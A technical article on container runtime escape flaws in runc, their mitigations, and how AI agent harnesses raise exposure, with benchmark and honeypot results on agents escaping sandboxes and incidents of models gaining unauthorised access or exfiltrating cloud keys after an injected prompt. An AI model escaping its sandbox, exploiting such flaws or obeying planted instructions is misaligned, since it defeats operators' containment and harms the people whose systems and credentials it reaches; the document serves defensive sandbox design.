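Suppose a container's IDs 0 to 65535 map to host IDs 100000 to 165535, and its root user, which belongs to no other groups, gains access to a host directory from which it can climb to the top of the host's file tree. For nearly every file on the host, this user is neither the owner nor a member of the file's group, so it gets only the permissions the file gives "others". The table applies this rule to files with their usual permissions.

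| Host file | Can user 100000 read it? | Can user 100000 change it? |
|---|---|---|
| `/etc/passwd`, the list of accounts | yes | no |
| `/etc/shadow`, the password hashes | no | no |
| runc, shells and other system programs | yes, and run them | no |
| private login keys in a user's home directory | no | no |
| source code that everyone may read, in a home directory that everyone may enter | yes | no |
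| the same source code, in a home directory closed to others | no | no |
| a file that everyone may write | yes | yes |
| files of another container with the same mapping | yes | yes |
| files of another container with its own range of IDs | only if others may | only if others may |

A program with the set-user-ID bit normally runs with its owner's privileges. It would run without them here because the kernel ignores the bit if the file's owner or group has no mapping in the namespace.

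A closed home directory protects its contents only if the lookup passes through it. If the leaked descriptor refers to a directory further down, the lookup starts there and skips the closed directory above it.

Kubernetes (2024) demonstrated an exploit of the 2024 flaw that worked in an ordinary pod (the group of containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit) but had much less effect in a pod with a user namespace. The project did not consider the flaw completely prevented, since the attacker still has whatever access the host's files grant to other users. On a host with careless permissions, that may include access to configuration files that contain passwords.

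Files that belong to the mapped user can also be dangerous if privileged software trusts them. Docker keeps remapped containers' data in a subdirectory of `/var/lib/docker`. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-21284* (2021), a remapped root with access to the host's file system could alter files there to make Docker write files with extended privileges, and so become real root on the host. Docker fixed this in versions 19.03.15 and 20.10.3.

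### Running as an ordinary user

Running the container's program as an ordinary user applies the same file ownership check. But without a user namespace, user 1000 in the container is also user 1000 on the host, which on many Linux machines is the first regular user's account. A leaked directory descriptor could then expose that person's private keys, which user 100000 could not read. Choosing an ID that nobody uses on the host avoids this.

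Daniel Walsh, who led container engineering at Red Hat, wrote in 2019 that the attack on runc's program file should not be possible in containers that run as non-root. Every process in the container has to run as non-root, so an operator who uses `docker exec` as root for maintenance removes this protection.

The bug record Prpič opened for the 2016 flaw describes an attack by a main process running as root. The attack would have been harder for a process running as an ordinary user, but perhaps still possible. On kernels with the old order in execve, a process with the same user ID could have followed the link to runc's directory in the moment after the dumpable flag came back on, but it would have had only that user's access to the host.

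### Dropped capabilities and system-call filters

Dropping capabilities removes root's exemptions from the kernel's rules, but root can still open its own files without them. Most system files on a Linux host belong to root and are writable by their owner. When Kubernetes (2026) announced the general release of user namespaces, it made the same point about all measures that leave a process's identity unchanged, saying that the process still has some "parts" of root.

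*LXC 1.0* (2014), a guide to LXC's security features, already expressed scepticism about capabilities in system containers, which run a whole Linux distribution. In practice, such a container needs the capabilities for system and network administration, and with them its root user can regain any others that the operator dropped.

A system-call filter checks which calls a process makes and the numbers it passes with them. A descriptor is one of those numbers, and the filter can't determine whether it refers to a file in the container or on the host. The filter can still block particular steps in an attack. Blocking ptrace, as Jay advised in 2017, would have stopped attackers from tracing runc init, though not from following its links in `/proc`.

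Limited capabilities and system call filters defeated most of Dragon Sector's early ideas. In one, the container's first process would create a new user namespace, in which it would hold every capability, and then wait for docker exec to join it there. Docker's default filter blocks the system calls this needs. The team's final attack worked in Docker's default configuration because it used only ordinary file operations.

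Docker's default capabilities and filter evidently did not stop the 2024 attack either, since Sarai did not count them among the workarounds.

### SELinux and AppArmor

SELinux gives each process and each file a label, and a policy states which labels may access which. It applies these rules to root too. It also checks access through a descriptor that another program opened, which gives it a further advantage over file ownership when a descriptor leaks.

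A Red Hat article on the 2016 flaw demonstrates this with a shell that opened an administrator's `.bashrc` file for appending and passed the descriptor to a program with the container process label, `container_t`. The kernel blocked the program from adding a line. The article also reports finding no rule that would let a container process write to a network connection opened by an ordinary host process. But SELinux did not stop a container from tracing a process that had just joined it, because runc gives both the same label. The article warns that some information could still leak and recommends patching.

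In 2019, Sarai found that SELinux protected users of Fedora's docker and podman packages, but not users of its moby-engine package, another build of Docker. Container processes with the label `container_t` may write to ordinary files only if those files are labelled `container_file_t`, and runc's program file has a different label. Under moby-engine, however, container processes appeared to run with the label `container_runtime_t`, which is meant for the runtime itself.

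Walsh called that part of the advisory incorrect. According to Red Hat, the tester had run moby-engine without `--selinux-enabled`, which would have protected it. Docker's own package, docker-ce, also left the option off by default. The two accounts differ less than Walsh's wording implies, since Sarai had limited the finding to moby-engine. An operator who checked only that SELinux was enforcing its policy on the host could have missed the problem, but would have found it by checking the label of a running container process.

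For the 2024 flaw, Red Hat's *RHSB-2024-001 Leaky Vessels* (2024) states that SELinux prevents container processes from accessing host content. Sarai more cautiously says that SELinux only reduces the effect of an escape. This seems right, because Red Hat acknowledged possible information leaks for the similar flaw in 2016.

AppArmor, which Ubuntu and Debian use, attaches its rules to paths. Docker's default AppArmor profile did not stop the 2019 attack, and nobody seems to have published a test of it against the other two flaws. In 2017, Jay was confident about SELinux but "not sure about AppArmor".

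Both systems also depend on the runtime to apply the label or profile, which the redirected writes of 2025 could prevent. When they did, the container's program kept runc's label or profile. According to OSV, runc's SELinux label is probably `container_runtime_t`, the label that left moby-engine exposed.

### Read-only storage for host programs

If runc's program file is on a read-only file system, the kernel doesn't let even root open it for writing. In 2019, Dragon Sector listed this among the ways to protect an unpatched runc. Brauner explains that Chromebooks already had this protection because they keep all their programs on a read-only file system, and that their version of LXD also doesn't run containers whose root user is the host's root user.

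The same measure would have blocked only two of the attacks in OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024), the ones that overwrite a host program. It doesn't protect users' data, or configuration files on writable storage that programs running as root will later use.

### The settings compared

The next table shows how each measure affects attacks using each of the three flaws. "Weakened" means the attack becomes harder or gains less. "Inferred" marks results deduced from how the setting and the flaw work, because the source does not directly report on that combination.

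| Setting | CVE-2016-9962 (joining a container) | CVE-2019-5736 (runc's program file) | CVE-2024-21626 (working directory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace without the host's root | weakened, inferred from *user_namespaces(7)* | stopped, according to Sarai | weakened, according to Kubernetes |
| Ordinary user for every process | weakened, inferred from Prpič | stopped, according to Red Hat | weakened, inferred from *user_namespaces(7)* |
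| SELinux | weakened, according to Red Hat | stopped with Fedora's docker and podman, not stopped with moby-engine, according to Sarai | weakened, according to Sarai |
| Default AppArmor profile | unknown, according to Jay | not stopped, according to Sarai | unknown: Sarai names only SELinux |
| System-call filter | weakened if it blocks ptrace, inferred from Jay | not stopped, according to Dragon Sector | not stopped, inferred from Sarai |
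| Dropped capabilities | weakened, according to SecurityWeek | not stopped, according to Dragon Sector | not stopped, inferred from Sarai |
| Read-only host programs | weakened, inferred from Red Hat | stopped, according to Dragon Sector | weakened, inferred from OSV |

The 2019 flaw was the easiest to stop because exploiting it required writing to one particular file owned by root. An attacker can reach thousands of files through a leaked directory, and some are usually open to any user. A setting that only restricts which files a process may use therefore can't make such a leak harmless.

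### Brauner's case against root in containers

Brauner argues that no combination of restrictions can make a container safe for untrusted work if its root is the host's root. AppArmor, SELinux, system-call filters and dropped capabilities all block particular routes out of the container, but the kernel still treats the container's user 0 as the host's user 0. An attacker who escapes by a route they don't block therefore has root on the host. With a mapped root, a mistake in the runtime does not give the attacker host root by default, and the attacker needs a further flaw in the kernel to get it.

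The LXC project, which Brauner helps to maintain, bases its security policy on this argument, holding that containers with the host's root "aren't and cannot be root-safe". Its developers know of several ways to escape them. They block the easy ones, but say blocking some of the others would disable so many core features that the average container would stop working. New escapes therefore don't normally get a CVE number or a quick fix. LXC regards containers with a mapped root as safe even without SELinux, AppArmor or filters, which it keeps as an extra layer in case of kernel flaws.

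runc's maintainers do repair escapes from root containers as vulnerabilities, since so many of their users run containers that way. They don't dispute LXC's reasoning, though. In 2025, when LXC appeared to have bugs similar to runc's, Sarai described its policy as understandable.

Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* says the best way to prevent attacks from within a container is to run applications as unprivileged users, and suggests remapping for applications that must run as root. The security firm ivision contrasts this advice with LXC's definition of a privileged container, which doesn't depend on which user a process runs as. LXC's definition is the better starting point for leaked descriptors, because remapping also covers commands that someone later runs as root.

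A more serious objection is that user namespaces give containers access to more of the kernel. Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* reports that operations such as creating a network bridge fail without a user namespace and succeed with one. With one, a request to nftables, the kernel's packet filter, also reaches code where attackers have exploited two earlier flaws, CVE-2023-32233 and CVE-2024-1086. Edera sells a competing form of isolation, but its point about the kernel is sound, and it counts against LXC's description of mapped containers as "safe by design".

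It is not a reason to give containers the host's root. These operations need capabilities inside the namespace, so an operator can use a mapped root and still drop the capabilities and filter the calls that the workload doesn't need. Brauner's argument is strongest for mistakes in the runtime, where the mapping limits the damage whichever file runc exposes.

### Defaults and compatibility

Docker uses no user-namespace mapping by default, but an administrator can turn one on for all containers with the daemon's `userns-remap` setting. The setting hides existing images and containers, because Docker has to change the ownership of their files and stores the remapped ones separately. Docker therefore recommends turning it on in a new installation.

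Podman's default depends on who starts the container. If an ordinary user does, Podman creates a user namespace in which the container's root is that user on the host. According to Red Hat, this was enough to stop the 2019 attack, because the runc binary belonged to the host's root. A leaked descriptor can still expose the user's own files. If root starts Podman, the container's root is the host's root unless the administrator maps it to another user.

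Kubernetes made user namespaces generally available in version 1.36, in April 2026, but a pod gets one only if it sets `hostUsers: false`. Support has been on by default since version 1.33, so pods can opt in without an administrator enabling the feature first (Kubernetes, 2025). Kubernetes gives each pod that opts in a range of host IDs that no other pod on the machine uses, so an escaped process can't act as the owner of another pod's files.

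Compatibility was long the main reason not to use these mappings. In 2019, Walsh wrote that "almost no one" ran containers with user namespaces, and blamed poor support in Linux's file systems. A container with shifted IDs could not use a volume until the software had changed the owner of every file in it, so containers with large volumes were slow to start. Linux 5.12 introduced ID-mapped mounts, which translate the owners as the container accesses the files and leave the owners recorded on disk unchanged, so the delay no longer grows with the size of the volume.

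Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* lists the requirements for running pods in a user namespace, which in practice include Linux 6.3 or later and, with runc, version 1.2 or later. These pods can't use NFS network volumes or raw disks, and can't share the host's network, process or inter-process communication namespaces. Kubernetes' *KEP-5607* proposes lifting the restriction on the host's network, at first as an experimental feature that is off by default.

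Before Kubernetes 1.30, a pod configured to use a user namespace could silently start without one if the container runtime didn't support user namespaces. Newer versions report an error.

A mapping inside the container doesn't restrict the runtime itself, which was the problem with the redirected writes of 2025. Running the runtime without root on the host limits what it can do. Docker and Podman offer this, and Kubernetes (2026) moved its version to beta in September with release 1.37. The Kubernetes version requires an administrator to create the surrounding user namespace separately, for example with rootless Docker, and some network and storage drivers may not work in it.

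## Running an agent's commands in a container

In an AI agent, a language model writes a command, a harness runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. The harness is the software outside the sandbox that passes commands in and returns the results. Each of these requests is a tool call. If the harness uses `docker exec`, every tool call makes runc enter a container that the agent may already have changed.

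The attacks on runc depended on someone on the host running a command in an existing container or starting a new one from the attacker's image. An administrator of an ordinary server may do this only occasionally, but a harness runs commands in the container all day at the agent's request.

### What a tool call gives an attacker

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes a harness of this kind, built for SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether AI agents can break out of containers. The agent has a tool for running shell commands. In the Docker tasks, the harness passes each command to `docker exec`, which starts a shell in the container to run it. In most tasks the agent is root in the container.

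The researchers add that much open-source agent software and many tools that developers run on their own machines rely on standard Docker isolation. This doesn't show how many of these programs call `docker exec` for every command, because a harness can also start one process in the container and send it all later commands. It is clearer that they depend on the container runtime. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, gives the 2024 runc flaw as an example of the weaknesses that agent sandboxes inherit.

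To attack runc from inside a container, an attacker first needs to run code there. On a web server, that means breaking into the service. An agent can run code from the start because that is its job, and even a non-hostile agent may install a malicious package or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file.

The agent's changes also last from one call to the next. It can replace files, and a process it starts in the background may keep running after the call returns, unless the harness kills it. In 2016, an attacker needed such a process to watch for runc init. The agent knows when runc will next enter the container, because its own call triggers this, and it can usually predict which program the harness will start, since that tends to be the same shell.

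| Attack | What someone on the host had to do | How a harness does it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2016-9962 | start a process while hostile code in the container is watching | every `docker exec` call |
| CVE-2019-5736, from a running container | start a program as root in the container, then use runc again | one call, then the next |
| CVE-2024-21626, attack 2 | start a process in a directory the attacker can predict and replace | every call that uses such a directory |
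| CVE-2024-21626, attack 3b | start a program the attacker has replaced | every call that starts a shell from the container |
| CVE-2024-21626, attacks 1 and 3a | start a container from the attacker's image | running an image built from files the agent wrote |

Frequent tool calls help attackers most with the 2019 runc flaw. To exploit it, an attacker had to wait for someone to enter the container, and then for someone to run the overwritten runc. The second wait could take days on a quiet host, but under a harness it lasts only until the next tool call.

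Attack 2 fails in the root directory, where `runc exec` starts by default. But `docker exec` starts in the directory that the container's configuration sets, which is often the project the agent is working on. The agent can identify this directory with its first command and, as root, can usually replace it. Some harnesses start each command in the directory where the last one ended, so that the agent can move around as in a terminal. This also lets the agent choose the starting directory. The advisory's exception for programs stored below the replaced directory rarely applies here, because a project directory seldom contains the shell.

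Images give an agent a separate route to an escape. Coding agents routinely edit build instructions. If a harness or build server then builds and starts the image, the agent can get an image it wrote to run without tricking anyone.

This affects how much an attacker could gain from the next flaw of the same kind and how long an operator can safely leave a host unpatched, but it doesn't make a repaired flaw exploitable again.

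### Designs that enter the container less often

A harness can avoid most of these entries by starting one long-running process in the container and sending commands to it over a connection. runc then enters the container only once, before the agent has done anything. But the process shares the container with the agent, and an agent with root can alter it, so the harness has to treat everything the process sends back as untrusted.

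The harness can also start a fresh container for every command. No hostile process from an earlier command is then left to watch runc, but the agent's files have to be kept between commands, usually in a directory that all the containers mount. If the harness also runs several of the agent's commands at once, it could recreate the conditions for the path flaws of 2025.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three designs that don't rely on entering an ordinary Docker container for each command. On claude.ai, the agent's code runs in a temporary container under gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program. The container's file system lasts for one session.

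Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's own machine and confines commands with operating system tools (bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS). A privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the confinement, and each time a persuasive hidden instruction or a tired user's click can get it to run the command unconfined. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw.

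The third product, Claude Cowork, at first ran the whole agent loop inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, so no process outside it could grant a command an exception. But the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so the developers moved the loop out and kept only code execution inside. They judged that this reduced security minimally, because the virtual machine still limits file and network access. That reasoning is sound for a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, but a developer who moved an agent loop out of a Docker container in the same way might go back to running every command through `docker exec`.

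Moving the loop outside also means the harness has to open files in a directory the agent can change, a problem runc has faced too. Anthropic warns that a harness must resolve symbolic links before it checks whether a path is allowed, because a link inside an approved folder can otherwise lead out of it. Even then, the agent can bypass the check if it can change the link afterwards, which is why runc came to use descriptors instead of paths.

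### How repetition adds up

Some attacks on a runtime are races, which succeed only if the attacker acts during a short interval. Suppose each entry into the container gives the attacker a chance *p* of winning. The chance of losing one race is 1 − *p*, and the chance of losing *n* independent races in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The attacker therefore wins at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

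If *p* is 0.5% and the harness makes 400 entries, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 87%. It reaches 50% after 139 entries. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any runc flaw.

| Chance per entry | After 20 entries | After 400 entries | After 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |

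An administrator who opens a shell in a container 20 times may reasonably ignore a race condition that an attacker has a 0.1% chance of winning on each attempt. If an operator runs 25 agents that each make 400 calls, and all of them are trying to exploit the race, they make 10,000 attempts, which is the case in the last column of the table.

The formula assumes that every entry has the same chance, whatever happened before. That assumption fails if the host may be patched, because *p* is zero on a patched host. If a host has a 50% chance of being patched, 400 entries at 0.5% each give an overall probability of about 43%, and more entries cannot raise it above 50%.

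A failed attempt can also end the attack, because the container crashes or someone notices and stops the agent. Let *q* be the chance of this on each entry, and *p* the chance of success. If the agent otherwise keeps trying, with no limit on entries, the attacker's chance of success is *p* / (*p* + *q*). With *p* at 0.5% and *q* at only 1%, that is one in three, compared with near certainty if nothing ever stops the attempts. A harness that shuts down a container after unexplained failures can therefore greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success, even if it misses most of those failures. However, an agent may learn from its failures, which would raise *p*.

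Measured attacks on the model itself offer a rough comparison. According to Anthropic, attackers who tried to plant hostile instructions in text that Claude Opus 4.7 read succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts. The formula gives nearly 10% for 100 attempts. Rounding in the 0.1% figure could explain the gap, or the attempts may not have been independent. Either way, the single-attempt rate is a poor guide to the risk when attackers can try repeatedly.

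Of the three leaks, only the 2016 one depended mainly on timing. The 2019 attack worked reliably, and the 2024 attack only required guessing a descriptor number. A harness enters the container often enough for an attacker to find the right number within minutes.

### What SandboxEscapeBench measured

Tool calls match the conditions these flaws require, but that matters only if agents can carry out such attacks. SandboxEscapeBench, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tests whether they can. Each of its 18 tasks has a planted weakness of a publicly known kind. Four tasks concern the software that manages containers across machines, eight concern the runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel.

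Marchand and colleagues ran each container inside a virtual machine and stored a line of secret text in a file on that machine. An agent succeeded if it retrieved the text, and the virtual machine still confined it afterwards. The researchers told the agents that they were in a container and had to get out, but not which weakness the container had. The agents did not have to avoid any monitoring.

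An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 based on how long it would take a security professional who knew container escapes, and two other experts checked the ratings. Each model attempted each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional | Success of the best original models |
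|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | under 10 minutes | high |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | high |
| 3 | 7, including two runc flaws | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | none |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | none |

The benchmark includes two runc flaws, CVE-2019-5736 and CVE-2024-21626, but not CVE-2016-9962. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each had a 40% success rate on the third level, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 56%. That rate pools seven tasks, so it does not apply to the runc flaws alone.

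Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of runs across all tasks, compared with 49% for Opus 4.5. Many runs cost around a dollar, and models succeeded more often when they could use more tokens. When the researchers told the models the weakness in advance, Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success rate on the hard tasks, while GPT-5 hardly improved. A published advisory gives the same kind of help to anyone attacking an unpatched host.

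Models also found four escape routes that the designers had not planned, which the researchers then closed. AISI's summary, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, notes that such gaps appear easily even when the people building a container setup are thinking about security.

The results were out of date within two months of publication. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five runs, including both runc flaws and the five tasks that no earlier model had solved. Marchand and colleagues describe the benchmark as saturated.

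They compare this 100% with a figure of 56% for Opus 4.5, which exaggerates the difference, because the 56% is a share of runs and the 100% is a share of tasks solved at least once. (The original results put Opus 4.5 at 49%. Leaving out the 13 runs interrupted by errors would explain most of the discrepancy.) Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 runs, so its comparable figure is 84%. It also had a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times Opus 4.5's limit. The advance is still large, since the two hardest levels went from no successes to at least one on every task.

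In all 14 of its failures, Mythos Preview broke its own sandbox, for example by crashing the container or the virtual machine, and could do nothing more. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same in 20 of its 31 failures. These crashes make the success rates hard to interpret as a measure of skill. They also show that *q* in the calculation above is not zero, because a clumsy attempt on a real host could end the agent's run and alert the operator.

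The benchmark's main limitation is that it tests known flaws on unpatched systems. The escapes in both runc tasks would fail against a current release. According to AISI, every successful breakout in the original tests used a vulnerability that was already public. The results are therefore strong evidence that an agent can exploit an unpatched host, but only weak evidence of what it could do against a patched runtime.

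Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment in July 2026 through a previously unknown flaw. This doesn't show that the flaw was in a container runtime, but an unreleased Anthropic model had already found a new path flaw involving `/dev` in runc itself. In November, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an escape, but operators can no longer assume that only specialists will look for flaws.

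### Whether agents try to leave

The agents in SandboxEscapeBench had instructions to escape. An agent fixing a program normally has no such instructions, and its inclination to leave a sandbox is separate from its ability to do so.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic of whether models escape their sandboxes. Each model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The following details come from *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 weakened sandboxes, including Docker containers, gVisor and virtual machines. The bait may be a file, a login credential or a simulated internet service. The task may sound urgent or involve searching for something, but the model is never told to leave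 the sandbox or permitted to use what is outside. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

The test distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox (or trying to), using something found there, and using it without reasonable grounds to think this was allowed. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but made unauthorised use of what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of unauthorised use was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reported a change in the same direction when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 two weeks earlier.

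The higher figures matter more than they may seem to for someone running agents on a weak host. A model that reads a host file and then stops has behaved fairly well by Siren's standard, but the file's contents are now in the model's context, and the harness may send them to a model provider or write them to a log. However, Siren's scenarios combine a weakness with a temptation, which most working days don't, and Anthropic cautions against reading the rates as the risk in ordinary use.

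When the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%, and to about 2% or less for the newest models. O’Rahilly and Kaviani combined this prompt with a tool for reporting weaknesses and with "auto mode", which checks commands before they run. According to 杨, unauthorised use then fell to zero in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. An operator can write such a prompt in minutes, but Anthropic stresses that it does not replace configuring and patching the sandbox.

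Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, which is separate from Siren. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state found that in 43% of the transcripts (36% for Opus 5.5), the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection applies to any low rate from an artificial scenario, including Siren's.

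Records of real use avoid part of this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An automated search of about 481 million transcripts, with a closer look at 9.2 million of them, found no other cases as serious. The search did not cover a case that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

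In the four cases, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. No runtime flaw was involved. Such mistakes deserve at least as much of an operator's attention as runc does, and the easiest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench also involved them. Still, Anthropic reports that it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, so even an ordinary assignment can lead a model to escape.

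A model's own inclination also gives little protection when the instructions come from an attacker. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher got an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud login keys and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped this, because the request appeared to come from the user. A model might refuse more often if the instructions were to carry out a known runc attack, but on an unpatched host the operator would be relying on that refusal.

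## Choosing and checking the isolation around an agent

An operator who can't rely on an agent to show restraint can still limit in advance what the next leaked file would expose. One option is to keep runc, patch it and add a user namespace. Another is gVisor, whose runtime, runsc, replaces runc and runs the container's programs on a second kernel. The strictest common option is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel that usually holds one workload. Firecracker runs microVMs, and Kata Containers uses microVMs to run ordinary container images.

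### What a leaked descriptor would reach

With runc, a leaked descriptor refers to a file on the host, even if a user namespace limits what code in the container can do with it.

According to gVisor's *Security Model*, gVisor doesn't pass any of a program's system calls directly to the host. Its own kernel, the Sentry, handles them and keeps the program's table of open files. If runsc left a host directory open in the Sentry's process, no file descriptor in the program's table would refer to it, and no link in the program's `/proc` would lead to it. An attacker would have to take over the Sentry to use the leak.

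If an operator runs Docker inside a microVM, a file descriptor leaked by runc exposes only the guest system, not the real machine. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper on Edera's hypervisor, concludes that an escape through the 2024 leak would affect only the guest. Anything else in that guest is still unprotected, so if two agents share a microVM, one can still use a runc flaw to reach the other.

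### How gVisor passes host files into its sandbox

gVisor puts host descriptors into its own sandbox process on purpose. A separate process outside the sandbox, the gofer, looks after the container's files. The Sentry once had to send the gofer a request for every file operation, which was slow. gVisor (2023) therefore made a faster mode, directfs, the default. It works in four steps:

1. The gofer enters a new mount namespace, assembles the container's file tree there and makes that tree its root.
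2. The sandbox process, which contains the Sentry, enters new user and mount namespaces and makes an empty directory its root.
3. The gofer sends the sandbox process a descriptor for each mount point over a local socket. gVisor's developers call this "donating" a descriptor.
4. The Sentry opens the container's files relative to those descriptors.

As in CVE-2024-21626, a process here holds a directory from outside its own root. The gofer opens the container's directories after it has cut their tree off from the host's, so a lookup with `..` stops at the top of the container's files. In the CVE, runc had opened `/sys/fs/cgroup` in the host's tree, where the parent directories led up to the host's root.

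Several other measures protect the descriptors. A system-call filter requires the Sentry to open files with a flag that makes the open fail if the path ends in a symbolic link. The sandbox process has no access to the host's `/proc`, so it cannot use magic links there. According to gVisor's *Filesystem*, runsc also makes sure no host directories leak into the sandbox process at startup.

directfs still gives an attacker who has taken over the Sentry more to work with. The filter has to allow the calls that open and change files, and the sandbox process needs the gofer's power to bypass file permissions. gVisor's developers acknowledge that they now depend less on the filter and more on Linux's separation of file trees. If runsc did leak a host directory, a captured Sentry could open files in it.

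An operator can turn directfs off, so that the gofer performs every file operation and the sandbox process can't open files. In gVisor's tests, directfs more than doubled the speed of looking up a file's details, but cut the running time of realistic workloads by only 12%. That difference may matter little for an agent's sandbox. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that sandboxes in two sets of Amazon's training runs spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model. For hostile code, turning directfs off seems worth the slowdown.

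Some optional features give the sandbox more access to the host. gVisor's *FUSE* describes how an operator can connect the sandbox to a file server on the host by passing in a socket. Settings in gVisor's *fsgofer* control whether the gofer may connect to sockets and named pipes on the host.

### Virtual disks and shared folders

A microVM also needs a process on the host, the virtual machine monitor, which holds the guest's disk and network connection open. Firecracker gives the guest a virtual disk, and the guest's kernel looks up all paths on it. A symbolic link that an agent plants there can't redirect a host process, because no host process follows it.

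Firecracker comes with a launcher, the jailer, which closes every inherited descriptor except standard input, output and error before it starts the monitor. Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* advises operators to run the monitor through the jailer, as an unprivileged user with access to as few host files as possible. A flaw in the jailer, CVE-2026-1386, meant that a symbolic link could make it overwrite a file on the host.

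Virtual disks are awkward for a developer who wants to see the agent's edits as they happen. Kata can also share a host directory with the guest through a host process called virtiofsd. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that virtiofsd carries out the guest's file operations on the host, and that Kata guests started from the same image can share cached file data. With a shared directory, a host process works in a directory tree that the agent can change, which is how runc's path flaws arose. Virtual disks, which Kata also supports, avoid this.

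The flaw in Docker Sandboxes on macOS was in such a file server. Intruder lists versions from 0.28.0 up to but not including 0.42.0 as affected. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026), version 0.42.0 also fixed a flaw that could expose host sockets, and nobody had reported attacks using either flaw.

### Speed, memory and compatibility

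A microVM takes longer to start than a container, but the difference is small compared with the rest of an agent's work. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) reports a runc startup time of 44 ms alone and 61 ms alongside a processor-heavy program. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. At Amazon, creating one runc sandbox on a Kubernetes cluster took a median of 2.2 seconds, or 3.7 seconds with network restrictions, so most of the wait came from parts of the system other than runc.

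A virtual machine's memory overhead can matter more than its time overhead. A virtual machine tends to keep memory that its programs no longer need. In agent tasks measured for *ParaCell* (2026), an existing method of returning this memory to the host left the host holding 35.8% more than the guest was using. ParaCell's own method reduced the excess to 0.2%, so the waste is not inherent in virtual machines. Kata also had the lowest web-server throughput at almost every file size in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), which compared it with runc.

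*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and 20% to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. A model takes 500 to 3,000 ms to answer, so the network delay hardly matters. The slower reads could matter more to an agent that compiles large programs. *Sandlock* (2026) warns of compatibility and speed problems with build tools that rely on subtle details of system calls.

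Missing features may rule out a sandbox before speed becomes a concern. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) notes that gVisor's support for graphics processors is experimental and lags behind new drivers, and that Firecracker cannot share folders through virtio-fs, which Kata uses. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of what a coding agent's user might need on five microVM sandboxes for macOS. SideKernel itself and Docker Sandboxes passed 19, and the other three passed 12.

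Tencent and Amazon have chosen different kinds of isolation. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), engineers at Tencent, report running millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Amazon's service, which created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, runs model-written code as root under runc. Yan and colleagues explain that microVMs would need bare-metal machines or nested virtualisation, and that gVisor only partly supports the packet filter they use to block outgoing traffic. Those obstacles don't rule out a user namespace or a system-call filter, but the service uses neither. Its developers don't claim that it protects against a malicious neighbour on the same machine.

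Amazon's design avoids entering the container through runc for each command by sending commands to a small daemon inside it. A command that does nothing takes a median of 2 ms. However, in a check of the live system, an unrelated workload could run commands in the sandboxes through the daemon, so the developers added an access token for each sandbox.

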